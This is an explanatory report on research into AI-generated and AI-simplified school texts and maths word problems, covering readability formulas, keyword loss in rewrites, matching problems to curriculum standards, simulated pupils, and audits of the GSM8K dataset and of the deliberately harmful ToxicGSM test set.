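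Because their method might "game" the formula by producing distorted or meaningless text, Bialik and Cummings asked a model judge to compare the rewritten passages with the originals. Faithfulness stayed between 4.0 and 4.3 out of 5, and invented facts remained rare or absent. This makes it less likely that the method lowers the formula's scores by writing nonsense.

But only ten of the 30 prompts involved rewriting a source, and nobody checked the judge's ratings against human ones. A passage can be faithful to its source without being easier for a child to understand. Bialik and Cummings acknowledge these limits and say people still need to review the texts before using them in class. Their prompts also started at grade 3, so they didn't test the method for first- and second-graders, for whom they say control matters most.

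One possible improvement is to guide text generation with a more direct measure of reading. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) replaces the readability formula with a model that predicts readers' eye movements, such as how long they will look at each word. Researchers would still need to test the texts with real readers, who should be children if the texts are for school use.

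### What a simpler version can lose

To test rewriting, Day and colleagues had two experienced educators write 60 passages at grade 12, each about 300 words long, on subjects including Vikings, black holes and the gymnast Simone Biles. Three models from 2024 rewrote them for grades 8, 6 and 4, using several kinds of prompt and producing 2,340 versions in total. The educators had also marked the keywords each passage should keep, about 15 on average. In a passage about ancient Egypt, for example, a teacher might want to keep "hieroglyphic" because it will be on the test.

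Depending on the model and prompt, the new versions kept between 56 and 81% of these keywords. A typical passage therefore lost between three and seven of its 15. The models kept more of them when the prompt listed the important words and phrases, but this had mixed effects on reading level:

| Model | Keywords kept, plain prompt | Keywords kept, with list | Average grade when aiming for 4.5, plain prompt | Average grade when aiming for 4.5, with list |
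|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56% | 73% | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3 | 63% | 81% | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59% | 78% | 6.3 | 8.0 |

The figures for keywords cover all three target grades. Claude 3 and Mixtral wrote harder texts when given the keyword list, probably in part because the words they kept were often long. With the list, GPT-4 Turbo kept more keywords and also wrote easier texts. A teacher who wants to keep the keywords may have to accept a higher score and explain the words in class.

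The more the models had to simplify a text, the more its meaning changed. Day and colleagues measured this with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts and gives 1 for a perfect match. For GPT-4 Turbo with the list, the average was 0.941 at grade 8, 0.919 at grade 6 and 0.908 at grade 4. Because the score covers the whole passage, these small differences don't show whether a missing detail was important.

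The sample passages show what can go wrong. In a grade 8 version of the text about black holes, "electromagnetic waves" became "electric rays", which is wrong. "Quasars" became "bright objects", so the pupil no longer learns the term. The original also explained that scientists can infer a black hole's presence from its effects, but the new version says its presence can be "seen" through them. A pupil could miss that the evidence is indirect.

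A grade 4 version of a passage about the racehorse Secretariat is easy to follow, and most of its facts are right. But it leaves out that he was the ninth winner of the American Triple Crown and still holds the record for the fastest time. Whether this matters depends on the lesson. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025), which classifies the mistakes in simplified texts, counts the loss of important information as an error, but treats importance as depending on the readers and how simple the text needs to be. Its examples include an easily overlooked change, from a study of "wildlife" to a study of "polar bears".

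Simplifying a text can also remove connotations. In a grade 6 passage about orcas, "the most formidable predators" became "the strongest hunters". "Formidable" suggests that other animals have reason to fear orcas, while "strongest" refers only to power. "Strongest" is easier for a sixth-grader, but a class studying how writers describe animals would lose a good example.

The same passage lost part of an explanation. In the original, orcas make waves to counter seals that perch on floating ice for protection. The new version calls this "a trick to catch seals" and says the wave flips the seal into the water, but no longer explains why the seal was on the ice. The black hole rewrite keeps its causal link. It splits a long sentence about matter heating up through friction, then continues with "This forms bright objects", so the reader can still see what causes the light. Day and colleagues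 didn't measure connotations or causal links separately, so these samples can't show how often models lose them.

Longer texts may lose more content when a model rewrites them. When Day and colleagues tried passages of over 600 words, the models tended to cut them to fewer than 500. Newer models may do better, but a teacher with a long article can avoid the problem by having the model rewrite it one section at a time.

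Day and colleagues also recommend avoiding large jumps between grades. A fourth-grade teacher will probably lose less content by adapting a grade 6 article than a grade 12 one. Before using the new version, the teacher should compare it with the original to check that the facts agree and that it keeps the key terms and every important explanation.

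## Checking that the task is neither too hard nor too easy

Simplifying the wording of a maths problem leaves the maths unchanged, so whoever adjusts the reading level also has to check whether the children can solve the problem and whether it gives them anything to practise.

### Three kinds of difficulty

A maths word problem can be hard because of its language, because of the concept or calculation it needs, or because of the reasoning that takes a child from the words to the calculation. This one has easy language and a hard concept:

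"A bag has 3 red marbles and 2 blue marbles. Sam takes out two marbles without looking. What is the chance that both marbles are red?"

The marble problem has a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 2.3, but like the Pikachu problem, it needs high-school probability. The chance that the first marble is red is 3/5. If it is, two of the four marbles left are red, so the chance that both marbles are red is 3/5 × 2/4, or 3/10.

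The next problem has the opposite fault:

"When the museum opened on Saturday morning, there were already 7 visitors waiting in the entrance hall, and before the first tour began another 5 visitors arrived. How many visitors were there altogether?"

It scores 11.9, close to the end of high school, but the child only has to add 7 and 5.

Reasoning can be the obstacle even when both the words and the numbers are easy:

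"Tom has 5 cards. He has 3 more than Ann. How many cards does Ann have?"

The answer is 2, but a child who sees "more" and adds will get 8. Walkington, Clinton and Shivraj (2018), in *How Readability Factors Are Differentially Associated With Performance for Students*, describe research in which unsuccessful problem solvers tended to work straight from the numbers and keywords, while successful ones first pictured the situation.

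Walkington and colleagues also point out that the maths can change while the language stays almost the same. Suppose a town of 100 people grows by 50 people every year. After three years it has 250. If it grows by 50% every year instead, it has about 338, and the child needs to understand percentages and exponential growth to work that out.

Comprehension questions vary in the same way. "What colour was the dog?" and "Why did Mia hide the letter?" could both follow the same easy story, but the second may require a child to infer something the story never states.

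### Checking a problem against a standard

A detailed curriculum standard lets a checker judge the maths separately from the language. The Virginia Department of Education's *Mathematics Standards of Learning* (2023) sets these limits for word problems with whole numbers:

| Grade | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | numbers up to 100, one or more steps | none |
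| 3 | numbers up to 1,000, one or more steps | up to 10 × 10, one step |
| 4 | numbers up to 1,000,000, one or more steps | one or more steps for multiplication, one step for division |

To use the grade 3 multiplication and division standard, a checker solves the problem, writes down every calculation, and compares the operations, numbers and steps with the limits. Here are three problems about a classroom:

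- **6 tables have 4 chairs each. How many chairs are there?** This needs only 6 × 4, so it fits.
- **12 tables have 4 chairs each. How many chairs are there?** This needs 12 × 4, which is outside the range.
- **6 tables have 4 chairs each, and 5 chairs are broken. How many are not broken?** The numbers are small, but the child has to multiply and then subtract, and the standard allows only one step.

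Checking only the numbers in the text of a word problem can miss calculations that are too hard for the grade. Suppose a farm picks 600 apples on Monday and 700 on Tuesday, then sells 400. All three numbers are within the grade 3 limit for addition and subtraction, but the child has to subtract 400 from 1,300, and 1,300 is over the limit.

A problem can meet the standard and still be unsuitable for the class. Standards are goals for the end of the year, so a problem that is suitable in May could be too hard in September. The range also includes problems as easy as 2 × 1, so it doesn't rule out those that are too easy. The limits on numbers and steps would allow the problem about Tom's cards in grade 2, even if it misled many children.

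Teachers don't always agree about standards either. In *EDUMATH*, Christ and colleagues asked teachers whether each problem addressed the important parts of its Virginia standard. Those who said no could answer that the problem was too hard, left out something important, missed the topic entirely or also needed other maths. The first two teachers to judge a problem agreed about 75% of the time on whether it matched its standard. The teachers came from an online US panel, so many had probably never taught Virginia's standards.

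### Whether a model can do the matching

Models were poor at matching maths problems to standards in 2024. In *MathFish*, Lucy, August and colleagues (2024) collected about 9,900 problems that two curriculum publishers had labelled with Common Core standards. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to find every standard that applied to a problem by choosing a broad area of maths, then a topic, then the standards. The model found exactly the right set 4.8% of the time and at least one right standard 50.2% of the time.

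Its wrong answers were often close in subject, and about 80% of the standards it chose were in the right area of maths. But only 45% were for the right grade, which makes the results much less useful for checking difficulty.

A checker who looks only at the operation in a problem can miss its purpose. GPT-4 made this mistake with one of the published problems. Pupils work out 90 − 45, 270 − 45, 270 − 135 and 360 − 135 in their heads, then explain how it helped to notice that the first numbers are all multiples of 90. GPT-4 classified the problem as subtraction and rejected a multiplication standard that the publisher had assigned to it.

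Lucy and colleagues also had three models write 100 problems each for given standards. Sixteen teachers who had reviewed curricula judged the problems, and so did GPT-4.

| Model that wrote the problems | Fully aligned, according to GPT-4 | Fully aligned, according to teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 76% | 19% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 84% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 52% |

GPT-4 ranked the three models in the same order as the teachers did, so it could help someone choose a model to generate problems. But it was far too lenient to be relied on to approve individual problems. It accepted a first-grade problem that added 11 and 12 beads, which was too hard because the standard limits the sum to 20. It also accepted a seventh-grade problem that supplied the formulas for the area and circumference of a circle, which was too easy because the standard requires pupils to know them.

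The researchers then used GPT-4 to label the test problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Most involved ordinary arithmetic, but some were well above elementary level, including grade 8 linear equations. GPT-4 often chose the wrong grade, so individual labels are unreliable. The overall pattern is more believable because other models solved fewer of the problems as the labelled grade rose.

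More recent results are better, though they measure something slightly different. In *EDUMATH*, Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025, agreed with two human reviewers 75% of the time on average, almost as often as the reviewers agreed with each other (76%). But the model and the reviewers were judging whether a problem met all four of the study's criteria, so the figure doesn't show how well Gemma judges alignment alone.

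### Asking a model what pupils will find hard

A standard specifies what children should learn, but it doesn't predict how many of them will get a particular problem right. Test publishers find out by trying their questions on pupils, which can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Asking a model to estimate the number would be much cheaper, but the estimates aren't very accurate.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave more than 20 models questions with the correct answers and asked them to estimate how difficult each question was. The questions came from the SAT (an American college admissions test), Cambridge English reading exams and the US medical licensing exam, and had difficulty ratings based on real test-takers. The average rank correlation between the models' estimates and these ratings was 0.28 overall and 0.41 for SAT maths.

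More capable models weren't necessarily better at estimating difficulty. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44. The advanced models tended to rate questions as easier than they were. Their ratings also matched one another more closely than they matched the test results, so a second model's estimate may add little. All of these exams are for older students, and estimates for young children could be better or worse.

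*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found a similar pattern on a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 again did best, and the more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty. When a teacher asks a model for a hard question, the class may therefore not find it hard, and a question the model rates as easy may not be easy for them.

*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports even worse results for maths questions. The researchers asked ten models what percentage of pupils in grade 4, 8 or 12 would correctly answer each of 631 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test taken by a representative sample of American pupils. The correlations between the predicted and real percentages ranged from −0.14 to 0.14, so the predictions were practically useless.

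### Having a model play the pupil

Another approach is to tell a model to answer as a child would and see what it gets wrong. This requires the model to make mistakes on questions it could easily answer correctly.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, tested 11 models on 489 questions from the same national assessment, about half of them maths and half reading. They placed the models and pupils on one scale with the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

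Chance of a right answer = e^(ability − difficulty) / (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))

A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of getting it right. If the pupil's ability is one point higher, the chance rises to 73%. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty from the share of pupils who got it right, then estimated a model's ability from its answers. They converted the model's ability to a percentile, with the average pupil at 50.

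The table shows how four of the models did on maths questions, first when answering normally and then when told to act as an average pupil in that grade.

| Model | Grade 4, normal | Grade 4, as a pupil | Grade 8, normal | Grade 8, as a pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 18.5 | 99.3 | 22.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 | 44.7 | 70.8 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7 | 58.9 | 43.5 | 49.0 |

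The instruction barely changed o3-mini's performance, while Qwen went from far above the average pupil to far below. GPT-3.5 Turbo performed plausibly as a fourth-grader but very weakly as an eighth-grader. Mistral was close to average in maths, mostly because it was already weak at maths, but it scored much higher in grade 4 reading. No prompt made any of the 11 models match the average pupil in every grade and subject. The two models trained for teaching did no better than the others.

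Even a model that scores at the 50th percentile could be a poor substitute for a child, because it might miss as many questions as a typical child but not the same ones.

Acquaye and colleagues had more success by simulating a whole class of pupils. For each question, a model answered as 300 pupils spread across the national assessment's levels, with 75 "below basic", 105 "basic", 75 "proficient" and 45 "advanced". The researchers then compared the share of simulated pupils who answered correctly with the share of real pupils who did. Averaging the results of three Gemma models gave correlations of 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12.

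Some models that were better at maths were worse at simulating pupils. Llama 3.3 70B answered 92% of the questions correctly by itself, but its simulated classes predicted real results less accurately than those of Gemma 2 27B, which got 74% right. The researchers suggest that a model that has difficulty with the questions may better reproduce where pupils struggle.

A high correlation means that a method puts questions in roughly the right order, but the predicted percentages can still be wrong. If a simulated class scored 90%, 80% and 70% on three questions that real pupils answered correctly 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, the correlation would be perfect even though every prediction was 30 points too high. A teacher could use such results to arrange a worksheet from easiest to hardest, but not to decide whether the easiest question is easy enough.

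The simulated pupils were also poor at reproducing real pupils' mistakes. Their most common wrong answer matched real pupils' most common wrong answer on 31 to 47% of questions. A question with four choices has only three wrong answers, so guessing would match about a third of the time. The method is therefore a weak guide to which misunderstandings a lesson should address.

Giving the imaginary pupils varied first names improved the predictions, and in a class of 50 it raised the grade 4 correlation from 0.62 to 0.72. The researchers can't tell whether the names made the prompts more specific or led the model to rely on stereotypes about race and gender. Because of this uncertainty, a school should be wary of using names, even if they improve the average result.

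Other researchers are trying to make better use of pupils' past answers. *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026) uses more than 250,000 answers to maths questions. A language model identifies the steps, skills and likely misconceptions in each question, and the system uses these to predict how hard the question is. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to imitate pupils at different levels of ability, instead of relying on a prompt.

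### How wording changes maths results

Children have limited working memory, and difficult wording can use up some of what they need for the maths. Walkington and colleagues give the example of a problem that compares the rates of two plumbers but begins with someone waking up to a flooded basement. The flood gives children more to read without helping them compare the rates.

Researchers studied about 1,000 questions from the American national assessment and an international test, which about 750,000 pupils in grades 4 and 8 had answered over almost 20 years. For each question, they looked at features such as its length, its pronouns and how concrete its words were. Features that made the text harder to process appeared to hurt struggling pupils more than others, and features that made it easier appeared to help them more.

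This kind of study can't show that the wording caused the difference, because complicated maths often takes more words to explain. Experiments can avoid this problem by changing only the wording. In one that Walkington and colleagues describe, Jamal Abedi and Carol Lord reworded 20 national test questions for 1,174 eighth-graders. They replaced unfamiliar words, simplified clauses and made abstract descriptions more concrete. Pupils did better on the reworded questions, and those from poorer families, those still learning English and those in lower-level maths classes benefited most.

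The museum problem could become:

"7 people were in line. 5 more people came. How many people were there in all?"

This lowers the score from 11.9 to 2.0, and the child still adds 7 and 5. Much of the improvement comes from removing the opening time, the entrance hall and the tour. An earlier analysis by Walkington and colleagues found that pupils did worse on problems with more sentences, so it makes sense to cut unnecessary details before splitting the sentences that remain.

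Using fewer words doesn't always make a task easier. Kan and Bulut (2015), in *Language Factor in Mathematics Assessments*, gave sixth-graders the same questions both as word problems and in mathematical notation, and the pupils found the word problems easier. A familiar situation can help a child see what to do, so a model that reduces every story to an equation could make the task harder.

### When an easier text leaves too little to practise

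Simplifying a maths problem can remove the reasoning that the child was meant to practise. A model asked to simplify the problem about Tom's cards might produce this:

"Tom has 5 cards. Ann has 3 fewer than Tom. How many cards does Ann have?"

The answer is still 2, and the new version is probably easier to understand. But "fewer" now suggests subtraction, so the child no longer has to notice that "more" can be misleading. A checker who compared only the numbers and the answer would miss this change.

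If a tool always gives weak readers the easiest version of a text, they also get less practice with the language that other children are learning, and could fall further behind. Walkington and colleagues note that reading is sometimes an essential part of a maths task. They add that maths requires specialised reading skills, which are prominent in the Common Core but hard to learn and rarely taught explicitly.

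The rewording experiments don't resolve this objection, because they measured how pupils did on the reworded questions, not what they could do months later. They do give a good reason to use plain wording in a test of addition, where a child who can add shouldn't fail because of details about the entrance hall. In a lesson on solving word problems, always using the short museum problem would leave out part of the lesson, but a teacher could start with it and then help the class through the longer one.

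The most direct way to check difficulty is to let children try the problems. In *EDUMATH*, 82 fourth-graders solved about 71% of the AI-written problems and 68% of the human-written ones, so neither set was trivial or out of reach for most of them. Teachers had screened the worksheets first, so this doesn't show how children would do on unscreened problems.

A teacher can learn a lot from a few pupils. When a child gets a problem wrong, the teacher can read it aloud and explain any unfamiliar words. If the child then solves it, the language was probably the obstacle. If not, the teacher can give the calculation by itself, such as 5 − 3. If the child can do that, they probably need help working out what to calculate. Otherwise, they need more practice with subtraction first.

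## What is in the maths problem sets that models learn from

When a model writes an unsuitable maths problem, the fault may lie in the examples it learned from. Researchers train and test models on large collections of problems, and the most popular for school-level maths is GSM8K. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, reviewed 213 studies of how well models solve word problems and found that 146 used GSM8K. Although its name is short for "grade school math", OpenAI built it to test AI systems, not to teach children.

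### How OpenAI made GSM8K

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) examines why models failed at problems with several steps and tests a remedy. One model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the one most likely to be right. This required thousands of new problems that were hard but not impossible for the models of the time.

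OpenAI hired freelancers to write the first thousand problems and solutions for GSM8K, then got the rest through Surge AI, a company that supplies people for such tasks. The writers received sample questions from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which they could copy, adapt or ignore. GPT-3 may therefore have written some of the questions in GSM8K, though the set is usually described as human-written.

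Hugging Face's *Grade School Math 8K* page lists 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps to solve, nearly all of them ordinary arithmetic. In one problem, Mrs. Lim got 68 gallons of milk from her cows yesterday morning, 82 yesterday evening, and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sold all but 24 gallons at $3.50 a gallon. A child has to work out this morning's milk (50 gallons), the total (200), the amount sold (176) and the revenue ($616).

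Cobbe and colleagues intended every problem to be solvable by "a bright middle school student", aged about 11 to 14. This limits how hard the problems can be, but they may not suit an average pupil of that age, let alone a seven-year-old.

To check the answers, OpenAI had workers solve every problem again, giving no one a problem they had written. It fixed or discarded any problem where the answers differed. Workers then solved a smaller batch again and still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, which Cobbe and colleagues took as the share with serious errors or ambiguities.

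An example problem in Cobbe and colleagues' paper has a mistake in its solution. Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six. Three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five. That makes 22, so 14 are left. The published solution adds an extra 3 to the number drunk, for no reason, and gets 11.

These checks cover only correctness. The problem about Henry's pills would pass them, since everyone who does the arithmetic gets $574. Nobody asked a teacher whether the problems were suitable for a classroom, which is understandable because OpenAI never meant the set to be used in one. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), OpenAI also published no datasheet, a document that explains what a dataset contains and what it is for.

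### What happened when a model copied GSM8K's style

For *MATHWELL*, Christ and colleagues tested whether GSM8K problems could serve as examples for a model that writes problems for children. They did it like this:

1. They put eight random GSM8K problems in a prompt, along with solutions in the form of computer programs.
2. They asked Llama-2 70B to write a new grade-school problem and a program to solve it.
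3. They repeated this many times, choosing another eight problems at random for each prompt.
4. They kept the results whose programs ran, and picked 100 of them at random.
5. Teachers judged whether each problem was solvable, accurate and appropriate.

Barely half of the problems were appropriate, and only 35% met all three criteria. With a sample of 100, the margin of error on the 35% is about nine percentage points. The figure also slightly overstates the model's performance because it leaves out problems whose programs didn't run.

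Christ and colleagues concluded that inappropriate problems like the one about pills are prevalent in GSM8K. Their evidence does not fully support this, because the teachers judged Llama-2's output, not GSM8K.

Llama-2 makes many mistakes that unsuitable examples can't explain. When Christ and colleagues later gave it examples that teachers had approved, 38% of the problems it wrote still failed at least one criterion.

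"Inappropriate" also covers far more than unsuitable subjects. In that later test, 65% of Llama-2's inappropriate problems were strange or unrealistic, and 23% needed no maths. Just under 5% had unsuitable content, or about two of the 250 problems that teachers read. Christ and colleagues give no such breakdown for the 100 problems based on GSM8K. Some of those may therefore have been unsuitable in the way the pills problem is, but most may only have been odd.

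It is also hard to work backwards from the new problems to the examples. If 5% of GSM8K were unsuitable, about a third of the prompts would contain at least one unsuitable problem (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%). Christ and colleagues didn't report whether such prompts led to worse problems.

They quote only one unsuitable problem from GSM8K, the pills problem, and don't estimate how many more there are. One teacher could estimate the share by reading 300 random GSM8K problems. Their teachers took about 42 seconds per problem when labelling the training data, so this would take three and a half hours. If 5% were unsuitable, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

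### What researchers have found by examining GSM8K directly

No one appears to have published a count of how often alcohol, drugs, gambling or violence come up in GSM8K. Researchers have examined the set directly, but for other purposes.

Strohmaier and colleagues, who mostly study maths education, sorted 100 random problems from GSM8K and 100 from SVAMP, another popular set, by how realistic they were:

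| Type of problem | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: ordinary arithmetic gives a sensible answer | 95 | 74 |
| Contextual: the child needs to think about the real situation | 2 | 0 |
| Weird: solvable, but the situation is unrealistic | 3 | 17 |
| Nonsensical: information is missing or the situation is impossible | 0 | 9 |

If only about 3% of the examples in GSM8K were weird, Llama-2 probably added most of the oddness itself rather than learning it from the dataset. The comparison is rough, because the teachers in *MATHWELL* had a broader idea of "strange". For example, they rejected a model's problem about how many legs a soccer team has, which Strohmaier and colleagues would probably have counted as standard.

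A weird problem can also be suitable for children. In one GSM8K problem, there are 27 unicorns left in the world, a third of them are in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. The answer, 6, is the number of female Scottish unicorns. Many children would enjoy this, and unicorns are on the list of topics that Christ and colleagues drew up with teachers. But the pills problem would probably count as standard, so this classification can't identify unsuitable subjects.

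Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, looked for stereotypes by using software to match names in 20 datasets to entries in Wikidata, a public database, and looking up each person's gender and occupation. In GSM8K, the most common occupations for men included several in sport, while those for women tended to be in entertainment.

This result needs some caution because most people in GSM8K are ordinary characters like Henry and Tina. If the software matched a first name to a famous person, it could record an occupation that the problem never mentions. Someone would need to read the problems to see whether, for example, the girls bake while the boys play football. Kraft and colleagues also read the papers that introduced 30 datasets, including GSM8K, and none of the papers mentioned any measure of toxic content.

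Many of the problems are written as if the reader lives in the United States. *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (2025) adapted the test problems for India, China, Japan, Korea and several African countries, replacing names, places, currencies, foods and activities but keeping the numbers and the logic. A teacher outside the US may need to make similar changes, since a problem about quarters and dimes is harder for a child who has never used them.

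GSM8K is public, so anyone could begin an audit by searching it for words such as "beer", "cigarettes" or "casino". Someone would still have to read the matches, and the search would miss problems that describe an unsuitable situation without using any such words.

### A problem set checked by teachers

Christ and colleagues collected the problems that teachers approved into a set called EGSM (Educational Grade School Math). For *MATHWELL*, they fine-tuned Llama-2 on GSM8K and some harder maths problems, then used it to generate 3,234 problems for teachers to mark. Every prompt included the same eight GSM8K problems, which the researchers had chosen as suitable with advice from teachers. EGSM contains the 1,906 problems that passed and 187 of the 250 problems from the finished MATHWELL model that teachers judged later, for a total of 2,093.

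One approved problem is about Barbie, who has 100 pink outfits, 20 more blue outfits than pink, and 50% more green than blue, for a total of 100 + 120 + 180 = 400. The problem works well for a pupil who has learned percentages, but not for a first grader. EGSM problems have no grade labels, so approval means only that a problem suits somebody between kindergarten and grade 8.

The checking was also less thorough than "teacher-approved" suggests. A member of the research team with teaching experience or training judged every problem, but 2,004 of the 3,234 had only one judge. When two people disagreed on a criterion, Christ and colleagues counted it as a failure, and when three did, the majority decided. A second teacher might therefore reject some of the problems in EGSM that only one person judged.

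Even so, Llama-2 did much better with these examples. The table shows how often its problems met all three criteria after different kinds of preparation.

| What Llama-2 learned from | Met all criteria |
|---|---|
| Random GSM8K problems in the prompt | 35% |
| EGSM problems in the prompt | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on GSM8K and harder maths, with eight suitable GSM8K problems in the prompt | 59% |
| Fine-tuning on approved problems only | 61% |
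| Fine-tuning on GSM8K and harder maths, then on approved problems | 75% |

The increase from 35% to 62% is far too large to be due to chance, but the examples may not explain all of it. The prompts with EGSM problems also named a topic, such as pizza or dinosaurs, while those with random GSM8K problems let the model choose. Naming a harmless topic could prevent some unsuitable stories by itself. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test the GSM8K examples with a topic and the EGSM examples without one.

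The three middle results are too close to rank. The last is clearly higher, and it came from a model trained first on GSM8K and then on the approved problems. GSM8K can therefore be useful for training a model to write problems, even if a teacher should read GSM8K's own problems before giving them to a class.

All these results come from Llama-2, which is old and weak by current standards. A newer model might write suitable problems even after seeing random GSM8K examples, because it would rely less on the examples to work out what a school problem looks like.

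### Problems designed to defeat models

Models soon became very good at GSM8K. In tests by Strohmaier and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 gave an acceptable answer 98.6% of the time. Researchers have therefore made harder versions, often by changing the problems in ways that no teacher would want:

| Set | What researchers changed | Share of problems models solved |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | replaced numbers with much larger ones | fell from 19.7 to 5.0% for a version of GPT-3 |
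| E-GSM | added long descriptions that don't matter | fell from about 93 to 80% for GPT-4o-mini |
| GSM8K-Scheherazade | linked up to ten unrelated problems, so that each needs the previous answer | fell from 97 to 50% for GPT-4o, with ten problems |

Christ and colleagues included GSM-Hard, a problem set defined by its huge numbers, in the training data for an early version of MATHWELL. The model often wrote problems with numbers too large for K-8 pupils. The researchers don't give a rate, but this is fairly direct evidence that a fault in the training data can turn up in new problems for children.

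In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 24 = 72 clips. If someone replaced 48 with 6,274,918, the method would stay the same, but the story would become silly because Natalia would have over six million friends. A model with a calculator could add 6,274,918 and 3,137,459 instantly, but a child would have to do a long, error-prone calculation without learning anything new about halving.

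A reading-level check wouldn't catch the problem with GSM-Hard's numbers, because its average Flesch-Kincaid grade is 4.21, almost the same as GSM8K's 4.24. Checking the numbers against the standard for the school grade would catch it.

Some changes that make problems harder for models can help pupils. Another set, GSM-IC, adds numbers the solver doesn't need. A teacher might do the same so that children have to work out which facts matter instead of combining every number they see. Whether this suits a class depends on the lesson's purpose, which a developer who downloads the set won't know.

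### ToxicGSM

In *SAFEMATH*, Basu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) deliberately put harmful content into the ToxicGSM dataset, so it is not evidence that GSM8K is full of such content. They wanted to know how models respond when someone asks for help with a maths problem that has a harmful story. Children sometimes copy homework questions from websites or worksheets into a chatbot, so a model could receive such a problem.

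Researchers selected about 4,000 GSM8K problems that take two or three steps. A model without the usual safety training then rewrote the stories to include harmful material, such as violence, hatred or fraud, while keeping the maths the same. Another model tried to solve the new versions, and the researchers kept about 1,900 that it solved correctly. Students and research fellows then checked that these were harmful and still made mathematical sense.

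ToxicGSM therefore doesn't measure how often the original problems are unsuitable. But it shows that checking that a problem is correct can't protect children from a harmful story, since every problem in the set has a clear question and a right answer.

Several models that specialise in maths repeated much of the problems' harmful language in their explanations. Basu and colleagues reduced this by adjusting the models' internal calculations during text generation, which also raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 5%. This could make a chatbot's explanation safer, but the child would already have read the harmful language in the problem.

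Basu and colleagues plan to release ToxicGSM to other researchers. Anyone who trains a model to write school problems should check that the training data doesn't include ToxicGSM, and should check any other dataset based on GSM8K just as carefully.

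## What tests of AI generators found

AI models have become much better at writing school maths problems, so the date of a test matters a great deal. *MATHWELL* (Christ and colleagues, 2024) compared six models, and about a fifth of the best model's problems failed at least one criterion. A year later, *EDUMATH*, also by Christ and colleagues, reported a failure rate of about 8% for three newer OpenAI models. However, the later test differed in several ways, and a model judged the problems.

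### Six models in 2024

The first comparison included OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo and four models that anyone can download: Llama-2, the maths specialists LLEMMA and MAmmoTH, and MATHWELL, the version of Llama-2 that Christ and colleagues had fine-tuned partly on teacher-approved problems. Every model was given the same kind of prompt, with eight approved problems as examples. An annotator with teaching experience judged 250 problems from each model without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the percentages that passed.

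| Model | Solvable | Accurate | Appropriate | Met all three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 94.8 | 95.8 | 84.4 | 78.8 |
| MATHWELL | 89.2 | 96.9 | 86.5 | 74.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88.0 | 89.5 | 75.5 | 62.8 |
| Llama-2 | 84.0 | 89.5 | 81.0 | 62.4 |
| MAmmoTH | 86.8 | 94.9 | 67.7 | 56.8 |
| LLEMMA | 48.8 | 63.9 | 41.8 | 15.2 |

The figures for accuracy and appropriateness cover only the solvable problems, while the last column covers all 250. The four-point gap between GPT-4 Turbo and MATHWELL could easily be due to chance.

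MAmmoTH's results show how far correctness and appropriateness can come apart. It wrote 217 solvable problems, which divide up like this:

| | Appropriate | Not appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 142 | 64 |
| Not accurate | 5 | 6 |

A school that checked only the answers would have accepted all 206 accurate problems, although almost a third of them were inappropriate. With GPT-4 Turbo, it would have accepted 30 inappropriate problems out of 227, or 13%.

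MAmmoTH also answered correctly more often than Llama-2 but wrote fewer appropriate problems. A model's skill at maths is therefore a poor guide to whether it can write appropriate problems for a classroom.

LLEMMA, the other maths specialist, did worst on every criterion, though it was about half the size of Llama-2 and MAmmoTH. In one of its problems, 12 cats eat 400 pounds of food on Saturday and 15 cats eat 500 pounds on Sunday. The total is 900 pounds, but LLEMMA multiplied each amount by the number of cats and got 12,300. Another problem has inconsistent numbers. Of 5,175 Pokémon, 310 are ground-type, 182 are water-type and 610 are neither. A child asked how many are ground-type or water-type could add 310 and 182 to get 492, or subtract 610 from the total to get 4,565.

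### From percentages to numbers of problems

Christ and colleagues sorted each model's inappropriate problems by fault and reported each fault as a percentage of them. For GPT-4 Turbo, 13.2% of the inappropriate problems had content unsuitable for a classroom. That is about 5 problems, or 2% of the model's 237 solvable problems.

The next table shows the whole number that best fits each share. Some totals are slightly higher than the earlier results imply (77 instead of 70 for MAmmoTH), possibly because a few problems had more than one fault.

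| Model | Solvable problems | Strange | Too hard | Unsuitable content | No maths needed | Language errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
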